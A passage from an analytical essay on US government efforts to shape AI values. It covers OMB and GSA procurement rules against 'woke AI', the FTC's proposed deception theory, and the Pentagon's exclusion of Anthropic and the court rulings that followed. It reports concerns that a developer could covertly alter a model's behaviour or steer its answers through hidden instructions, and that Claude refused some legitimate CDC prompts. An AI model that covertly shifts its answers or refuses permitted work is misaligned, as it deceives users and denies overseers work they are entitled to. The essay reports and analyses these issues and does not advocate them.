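An agency that wants more assurance can ask how training affected accuracy, what instructions the system prompt contains for disputed questions, and which answers the filters block. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use paired prompts on political topics. Vendors may have to disclose any training done abroad and any changes they made to comply with a foreign government's rules. Disclosing those changes could reveal the effects of content rules like China's.

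In his memo, Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data where practicable. He sets no passing score and lists no forbidden statements. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the memo doesn't bar any particular model and mainly requires information.

The memo still gives agencies some power over vendors. Contracts should treat the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting staff, on 8 May. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies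 to apply its requirements to them. It expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

This disclosure is a sensible start against hidden steering, because an agency can judge a model much better after reading its system prompt and bias tests. But Vought does not require agencies to publish what they receive. A contracting officer could know about a political instruction without the civil servant using the model, or the citizen whose letter it answers, knowing about it.

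### Three versions of a contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the government use to buy goods and services, then wrote a standard clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. It again called "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" a dogma and let the government test any system it bought against benchmarks it did not have to disclose.

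The March draft would also have let agencies use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. These terms would have overridden limits that developers set on their own models, which was also the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

Companies objected strongly. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* noted that the draft had no standard for distinguishing ideological content from legitimate safety measures. If a company tested its model for demographic bias, as some state laws increasingly require, federal officials might count the testing itself as ideology.

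GSA published a new draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares it with the March draft and finds that GSA removed the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose, but made the duty to be unbiased stricter. Vendors now had to "ensure" compliance, where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. The new draft also listed ways ideology might enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and system prompts.

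GSA received more than 75 comments on the rule. The software company Palantir asked GSA to withdraw it, calling it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for other companies' models (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). A coalition of contractors wrote that its members could not generally guarantee a model's neutrality. The app industry's trade association, ACT (2026), wanted GSA to disclose its benchmarks and to spare vendors who had chosen their training data in good faith.

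GSA backed down on much of this in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Commercial efforts to ensure unbiased AI | Ensure unbiased AI | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
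| Dogma named | DEI | None; "ideological dogma" in general | None |
| Government's own tests | Yes, with no duty to disclose them | Yes, disclosed only if used to justify action against the vendor | Yes |
| Suspension of the model | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's cost if the agency ends the contract for cause | Reasonable decommissioning costs | Capped at a percentage set for the contract | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

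The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so a formal rulemaking still has to follow.

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, greeted the deletion of the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thinks the changes reflect how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. GSA could not remove the requirement altogether because the executive order still binds agencies. Vendors must still provide documents about the principles on request.

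The government also kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what this phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject any content they call ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks officials still have some room to coerce vendors, but much less than under the drafts.

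Both concerns are reasonable. The final clause requires less of vendors than the June draft did, but it lets agencies suspend a model at any time. A cautious vendor that doesn't know what the tests penalise might avoid subjects that no official has complained about. There is no evidence yet of how agencies use the tests.

### The Pentagon's templates

On 20 October, John Tenaglia, who oversees the Pentagon's contracting policy, told the armed services and defence agencies in a memo that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). He attached three templates: a form for choosing which disclosures to require, instructions for companies bidding on a contract, and language for the contract itself. Buyers may adapt the templates to the use and risk of each system.

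The guidance applies the principles to the department that buys for the military, even though M-26-04 exempts national security systems. It keeps M-26-04's emphasis on documents. The flexibility is practical, because a model that summarises equipment manuals raises few political questions, but it also means two offices could apply different ideas of neutrality to the same model.

### The FTC's theory of deception

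On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) released a proposed policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The proposal would reach into the private market, where the White House had advised hesitation in 2025. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct, and the statement would explain how it interprets that law without creating a new offence.

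The commission argues that because companies advertise their models as accurate tools that serve the user's purposes, consumers can reasonably expect answers that are meant to be accurate. A company that secretly steers the answers towards an ideological goal violates that expectation. The commission would consider this deceptive even if the company had never expressly promised neutrality. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), hallucinations, the false statements that models make because of technical limits, are not deceptive by themselves.

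A company could avoid the charge by being open about its aims, but the passage reproduced in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) sets a demanding standard. The company would have to make clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those that consumers requested or would otherwise expect.

The theory is persuasive when a company is clearly steering its chatbot's answers. If a company advertised its chatbot as a reliable guide to history and secretly instructed it to deny the killings at Varren, most people would agree that the company had deceived its customers. The theory is harder to apply when the company believes its instruction makes the answers more accurate.

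Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that the proposal is narrower than its rhetoric suggests, because it applies the law to companies' claims about their models, not to the models' output. A company could make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked, as long as it did not represent the chatbot as something else.

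But Moriarty also explains why this limit may have little effect. The commission treats an ordinary advertisement for a capable AI system as an implied promise that its answers are free of ideology. On that reading, almost every AI company has made the promise and would need a prominent disclaimer to withdraw it. In its *International Harvester* decision, the commission refused to treat pure omissions as deceptive because that would have extended the concept of deception almost without limit.

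Moriarty also sees an inconsistency in the record of FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Ferguson had earlier dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, writing that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The complaint is not public, so Ferguson may have had a good reason to treat the two matters differently.

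### The claim about Colorado

The FTC's proposal also grew out of a campaign against state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which told the commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". Federal law can override, or preempt, a state law that conflicts with it.

The main target was Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required measures against algorithmic discrimination, meaning automated decisions that disadvantage people because of traits such as race. The administration worried that a company might make its model less accurate to avoid liability for disparate impact, a practice that harms one group more than others, whatever its intent. For example, a lender whose model predicted defaults correctly but rejected more applicants from one group might alter the predictions. In its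 announcement, the FTC wrote that the law "appears to coerce" companies into serving the state's ideological objectives.

This is a real trade-off in some lending and hiring systems, but it's a weak case for preemption. Moriarty notes that the original act never expressly told companies to embed ideological bias. A company could also have obeyed both laws by telling consumers how it had adjusted its model. The commission avoided the firm conclusion the White House wanted. It wrote only that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal scheme, and didn't establish that Colorado's law conflicts with one.

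*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that Colorado had also repealed the original act before the proposal came out. Moriarty adds that the replacement act uses existing federal and state civil rights law to measure bias. The FTC's text calls the act "recently revised", so the commission knew of the change, but its argument fits the old version better.

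### Objections to the proposal

EFF wants the FTC to drop the proposal. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) says that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth" and should focus on protecting consumers. EFF filed its comment jointly with two other advocacy groups, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026).

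Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects to the proposal on First Amendment grounds and adds that the commission identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer. It compares the proposal with the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit TV ads that marketed sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

In a comment published by TechFreedom, a think tank that is often sceptical of regulation, Sayyed (2026) accepts part of the FTC's reasoning, agreeing that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. He cites recent FTC cases against companies that misrepresented how well their AI worked. The commission could test those performance claims, but political neutrality is much harder to test, as the question about family wealth shows.

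Some in industry want the commission to bring only that kind of case. Writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, Beaudet argues that Section 5 should apply to material misrepresentations and not to bias mitigation itself. He adds that disparate impact is often the only workable way to challenge algorithmic discrimination, because an AI system has no intentions for a court to examine.

These objections weaken the theory of an implied promise more than they weaken a rule against express lies. To enforce that promise, the FTC would have to decide which departures from accuracy were ideological, and whoever controls the commission would make that decision. A later administration could use the same theory against models with a conservative slant.

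The comment period ended on 31 July, and the commission then began processing the responses, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026). The Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal at the end of August, and the commission does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

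### Whether any developer changed a model

There is no public evidence that any developer changed a model because of these rules. Google corrected Gemini's pictures in 2024, and Meta announced its efforts to reduce Llama's political lean three months before the 2025 order. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests in the months after the order, but neither presented the work as a response to it. The timing is consistent with both political pressure and a wish to keep conservative customers.

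The rules themselves are one reason to expect little change so far. A vendor could meet M-26-04's minimum requirements largely with documents that developers already write for other customers, and GSA's clause took effect only in October 2026.

An unannounced change would also be hard to detect. Researchers could ask older and newer versions of a model the same political questions and measure any shift, but they would not learn the motive. They might miss the change if a company added a hidden instruction only to the version it sells to the government.

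## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The rules on "woke AI" mostly require developers to provide documents. In early 2026 the US government went much further against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. After Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of Claude, the government excluded the company from military work and ordered every federal agency to stop using the model. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

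### Two limits on military use

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick and attack a target without a human decision.

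Both bans were contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the military used Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials accepted the bans at first, and gave the company a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's own AI platform, and officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did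 not anticipate.

The Pentagon objected to such limits in principle. Michael later wrote that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law required. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

### The ultimatum and the bans

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second implied that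 national security depended on it.

On 26 February Amodei announced publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the Pentagon makes military decisions, not private companies.

President Trump responded on social media the next afternoon, shortly before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. His words recalled his 2025 order on "woke AI", but the government did not base the designation on it. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

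Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), the government usually gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to adversarial governments. The Pentagon told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the Office of Personnel Management, had already begun to cut off access.

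Negotiations continued after the formal decision. The next morning, 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers from its national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. The 2018 act requires challenges to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

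The early rulings already differed. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the President's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under Section 3252. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*).

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

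The government also placed export controls on two Claude models in June 2026. Those controls have since ended, and Anthropic did not challenge them in either case.

The final rulings came a month apart:

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 (2010) | Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
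| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice to Anthropic | Should have come before the decision | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
| Result | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The two courts could both be right about the meaning of "supply chain risk", because Congress worded the laws differently. But they disagree directly about the Pentagon's motive.

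### The finding of retaliation

The First Amendment generally prohibits officials from punishing someone for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures, and that those measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

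Lin found that Anthropic had shown this and that the government had no adequate answer. Apart from the posts by Trump and Hegseth, her main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that the two bans had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

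In his memo, Michael also claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a new version, which the Pentagon tests before using.

The government did not dispute this evidence but argued that Anthropic might secretly build "its moral and policy judgments" into a future version. This concern is more serious, because testers can miss a change that appears only in unusual situations. But it applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public disagreement with the Pentagon set it apart.

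Lin also faulted the government for giving Anthropic no chance to respond before the designation, and Hegseth for not explaining why milder measures would fail. She rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Her judgment cancelled the designation under Section 3252 (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026), and the government said it would appeal (The Next Web, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). Michael soon announced that the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). The designation under the 2018 act was still in force.

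### The majority in the D.C. Circuit

The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it. The person's aim must be to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how the product works or how people use it. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only people with hostile intentions.

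Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. They took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading, a supplier's motives do not matter.

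In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

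There is little evidence about that operation. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude. Lin found no sign that Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to it. His assurance settled the matter for that operation, but a commander could still reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object to a later one.

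The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety, but saw no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. In the passage that Reason reproduces, Katsas writes that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Negotiations continued even after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the term on lawful uses.

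The order of events cannot show why the government excluded Anthropic. Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the contract term and publicly criticized the government, so whatever followed could have been a response to either. Michael's memo mentions both. One of the government's arguments in California also fits poorly with the majority's account. Government lawyers said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the rights the contract gave the Pentagon, and Lin inferred that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have protected the company.

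A wish to make an example of Anthropic explains the scope of the measures better than the refused contract term does. The refused term can explain why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, which was the only decision before the D.C. Circuit. It does not explain why civilian agencies had to drop Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using it.

### Trained values as a security risk

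The D.C. Circuit majority lists the values that Anthropic trains into Claude among the company's "restrictions", next to its terms of use. These restrictions include Claude's refusal to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the written constitution that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The majority quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that this training makes Claude respect "values such as individual privacy and political freedom". A federal appeals court has therefore treated a model's trained values as part of what makes the model a national security risk.

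This is reasonable from a military buyer's point of view. A model that gives weight to privacy might decline to search intercepted messages for a bomber's name, and an officer who depends on it needs to know that beforehand. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

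The evidence that training caused problems for the military is weaker. In California, government lawyers repeatedly cited an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Military users had a separate version, Claude Gov, and Anthropic had received only positive comments from the government about Claude's performance.

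The majority's reasoning could also apply to other companies, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. The Pentagon could then choose which developers' values count as a danger. A company that wants military contracts has a new reason to train fewer limits into its models, or at least into the versions it sells to the government. This is an inference about incentives, and the court did not order Anthropic to change Claude's constitution.

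### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought the 2018 act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the First Amendment question. At the hearing she had told Anthropic's lawyer, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

In her dissent, which CCIA quotes, Henderson argued that Congress wanted to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had deceived nobody about its two bans, which the Pentagon could read in the contract. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor is certain to "manipulate" its product if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

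The wording of the act gives some support to each side. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, which suggests it wanted a broader law. But most of the acts listed beside "manipulate" are what a spy or saboteur would do, and a word in a list normally takes some of its meaning from the others. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that what Congress said at the time also contradicts the majority's dictionary definitions.

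Henderson's reading would create a problem for the Pentagon if a supplier had no hostile intent but its product was unsuitable for war. The usual solution is to buy a different product, which does not require finding that the supplier endangers the country.

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the petition (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

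In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, although such rehearings are rare. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November, and no decision appears to have followed. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude under the 2018 act.

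### Declining to buy

The lawsuits involve three powers that are easier to judge separately. The least controversial is the power to buy from another supplier. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free" to choose its AI supplier, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

The best argument for this freedom is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's management. The same reasoning supported Truman over his scientific advisers in 1950. A supplier that forbids lawful uses gains some influence over operations, which could matter at a critical moment. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier with this kind of control leaves the military uncertain about a tool it depends on. His organisation,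 the America First Policy Institute, generally supports the Trump administration's policies.

On the other hand, "lawful" use includes anything Congress has not yet thought to prohibit. If AI makes it cheap to assemble a file on every citizen from data the government can already obtain, the supplier's refusal may be the only limit on such surveillance for some years. A buyer as large as the Pentagon could remove that limit throughout the industry by insisting on the same term in every contract. This is a good reason for Congress to pass a surveillance law, but it does not give Anthropic a right to a contract.

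The Constitution also limits the government's freedom to choose suppliers, because the government may not end a contract merely to silence a critic. When Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### Barring contractors from using Claude

The Pentagon buys much of its technology through contractors, so it could decline to buy Claude and still end up with Claude inside a targeting system built by another company. A ban on direct purchases alone would do little to protect the military from a model it distrusted. This argument justifies a ban on Claude in the systems that contractors deliver to the Pentagon.

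It does not justify Hegseth's order of 27 February, which covered all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. Government lawyers conceded in California that no statute allowed this and did not defend it. They also told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that even a contractor writing software for a national security system could use Claude as a tool under a general licence.

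Those concessions made the designation much narrower than the order Hegseth had announced. But Hegseth never formally withdrew the order, and his lawyers had refused to accept an injunction against it. Before Lin suspended it, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had told the company they had doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A contractor that depends on military business might reasonably have stopped using Claude in all its work to be safe, even where the law didn't require it.

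### Punishing the developer

The government says it was protecting the military, and it does not claim a right to punish Anthropic for its views. In its view, a supplier's conduct in negotiations is evidence of how it will behave later, so a company that uses the press to pressure the Pentagon over a contract might also use its control over a model to pressure it in a war. The government's lawyers argued that judges should defer most to this kind of prediction about national security, according to Law&Crime. They have a point, since a court has no good way to test a forecast about sabotage, and soldiers would bear the consequences of a wrong one.

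But officials did not behave as if they believed the forecast. Hegseth considered forcing Anthropic to supply the model, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with uses in cyber defence, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it. A government could consistently want a model for finding software flaws and distrust it in combat, but it probably would not give an intelligence agency software from a company it suspected of sabotage.

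If the measures were a punishment, they may mainly harm people outside Anthropic. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies wrote that the measures would discourage open debate among those who best understand how the technology could go wrong. An engineer who knows that a model cannot reliably tell a soldier from a farmer now has a reason to keep quiet, as scientific advisers did after the Oppenheimer hearing of 1954.

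## Where the comparison between science and AI values holds and fails

The seven cases range in severity from executions to contract terms.

| Case | Authorities' aim | Means | Who cooperated | Distortion | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics, 1929–48 | Quick harvests, a loyal science | Appointments, arrests, dismissals, a ban on teaching | Lysenko's followers, farm officials | Theory of heredity, teaching, farm records | Open critics in 1936 and 1948; breeders who quietly used genetics |
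| Soviet physics and biology, 1949–65 | Ideological loyalty | A planned conference, philosophical charges, protection of Lysenko | University physicists, philosophers, Lysenko's followers | Careers in physics; biology teaching until 1964 | Academy leaders, nuclear physicists, a secret ballot |
| German science, 1933–45 | "Aryan" staff, racial policy, rearmament | Dismissals, grants, posts, access to prisoners | Stark's movement, human geneticists, learned societies | Who could be a physicist; expert opinions on heredity; research ethics | Laue; physicists with military and industrial patrons |
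| US nuclear research, 1942–54 | A weapon and its secrecy | Divided knowledge, clearances, the Oppenheimer hearing | Most project scientists; Teller | Advice on policy, hardly the physics | Franck, Szilard, Smyth, Los Alamos staff |
| Chinese AI rules, since 2023 | Political control, public safety, a strong industry | Registration, tests before release, filters | Developers, test coaches | Answers on politics and history | Little in public; officials' own fear of falling behind |
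| US rules on "woke AI", since 2025 | Accurate and neutral models, without DEI | Contract terms, disclosure, a proposed FTC policy | Vendors | None shown so far | Trade associations, EFF |
| Exclusion of Anthropic, 2026 | Military use without a supplier's limits | An ultimatum, a designation, a ban across government | Civilian agencies | None shown in Claude; possibly open debate | Anthropic, Judges Lin and Henderson, rival firms' employees |

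### Patterns, and the cases that lack them

Lysenko rose because he promised the authorities what they wanted sooner than honest specialists could. Stark offered the Nazis a physics to match their racial doctrine, but they had little use for it. The bomb project doesn't fit this pattern, since its scientists delivered the weapon they promised. The AI cases don't fit it either, because no developer has yet risen by offering a government a doctrine of its own. Chinese companies did, however, help write the standard that officials test them against.

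Vague rules are more common. Soviet scientists had to guess what counted as idealism, Chinese companies have to guess what harms "the nation's image", and American vendors don't know what federal testers will treat as "unsolicited ideological content". People who can't tell where a limit lies tend to stay well inside it. An opinion article in The New Republic argues that American AI companies are already over-complying for this reason, which is plausible but unproven. The Pentagon's demand was much less vague, because Anthropic knew which two limits it had to give up to allow "any lawful use". German physicists had no binding doctrine to guess at, since the party never adopted Stark's.

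Scientists under both dictatorships complied outwardly. Soviet breeders credited Michurin for wheat they had bred with genetics, and German biologists described basic research as essential to the war. Anthropic, by contrast, refused openly in its dispute with the Pentagon. Outward compliance probably also protects AI developers less than it protected plant breeders, because officials judged a breeder by his seed but can judge a chatbot by what it says. A Chinese developer that praised socialist values would still fail the test if its model contradicted them.

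In the Soviet and German cases, people inside a profession also used the state against their rivals. The Oppenheimer case is less clear, because Teller testified against Oppenheimer but an official, Strauss, drove the proceedings. There is no sign that a competitor asked for Anthropic's exclusion, and employees of other AI companies opposed it.

### Facts, values and permitted uses

Most objections to the comparison hold for some kinds of control but not others. A government may try to control a model's factual answers, its position on contested values, or the uses its developer permits. In the invented case of Varren, examples of these are the model's answer on who fired first, its position on how far public order should outweigh the right to strike, and whether the police may use it to identify strikers in photographs.

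One objection to the comparison is that Lysenko's critics could in principle refute him by growing wheat, whereas no experiment can show that a model should put privacy above security. This is correct for contested values. The comparison with genetics fails there because somebody has to choose between the values, and there is no independent result for politics to distort.

A model's factual answers can be tested against evidence, as farming methods are tested by harvests. Archives can contradict its account of a massacre, and blood tests can contradict what it says about lead poisoning. But tests help only if people are free to act on the results. Vernalization was known to be a failure by 1935, yet Lysenko kept his institute for another thirty years. The German race offices kept using expert opinions that no practical failure would expose. A model's values have even fewer outside checks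 than those opinions had, which is a reason to care more about who sets them.

Another objection is that an elected government has a better claim than a company to set an AI's values. The government has a strong claim over how AI is used, as Truman had over the hydrogen bomb. It also has some claim over contested values, at least in the models that civil servants use. That claim is weaker for models used abroad, by people who can't vote in its elections.

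Voters cannot decide what is true, so winning an election gives a government no authority over facts. Grimes (2025), in *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker*, recalls that from 1999 the elected South African government of Thabo Mbeki embraced the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, but the health minister still denied patients antiretroviral drugs and recommended diets and alternative medicines. Researchers later estimated that over 330,000 people died as a result.

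AI developers also differ from scientific academies because they are companies, whose owners are normally entitled to decide what the product is like. Members of the Soviet Academy rejected Lysenko's ally by secret ballot in 1964, but a company's staff cannot vote down its owner. A company has no agreed tests of its own for contested values, so a government that overrules it replaces a private decision with a public one. That may be unwise, but it is not capture in the sense that the Soviet state captured genetics.

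The objection is weaker when a developer reports a technical finding, such as Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. Engineers can test that claim, and punishing a company for making it could distort their advice.

A purchasing rule is clearly less severe than a purge. Crease (2025), in *Can we compare Donald Trump's health chief to Soviet science boss*, makes a similar point about American science policy. Stalin murdered and imprisoned his opponents, while the current administration defunds and fires its own. Losing money can still change what people say. Small measures can also add up, and Grist's *The Trump administration's assault on science feels eerily Soviet* cites the scholar Kim Scheppele, who calls the result a "Frankenstate", a government that combines the most authoritarian elements of democratic ones, so that each policy looks defensible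 by itself.

This argument depends on evidence that control is accumulating, and the evidence on AI is mixed. The GSA's purchasing clause became much weaker between June and October 2026, but the measures against Anthropic went well beyond a refusal to buy.

Finally, we cannot estimate probabilities from seven chosen cases. Most of them are well known because they caused conflict, and a fair sample would include the many occasions when a ministry directed research and nothing went badly wrong. But a single case can refute a general claim, as German race science refutes the idea that practical demands always correct bad science. The cases also show in detail how control works, so people know what to look for in AI.

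### Grok as a test of private control

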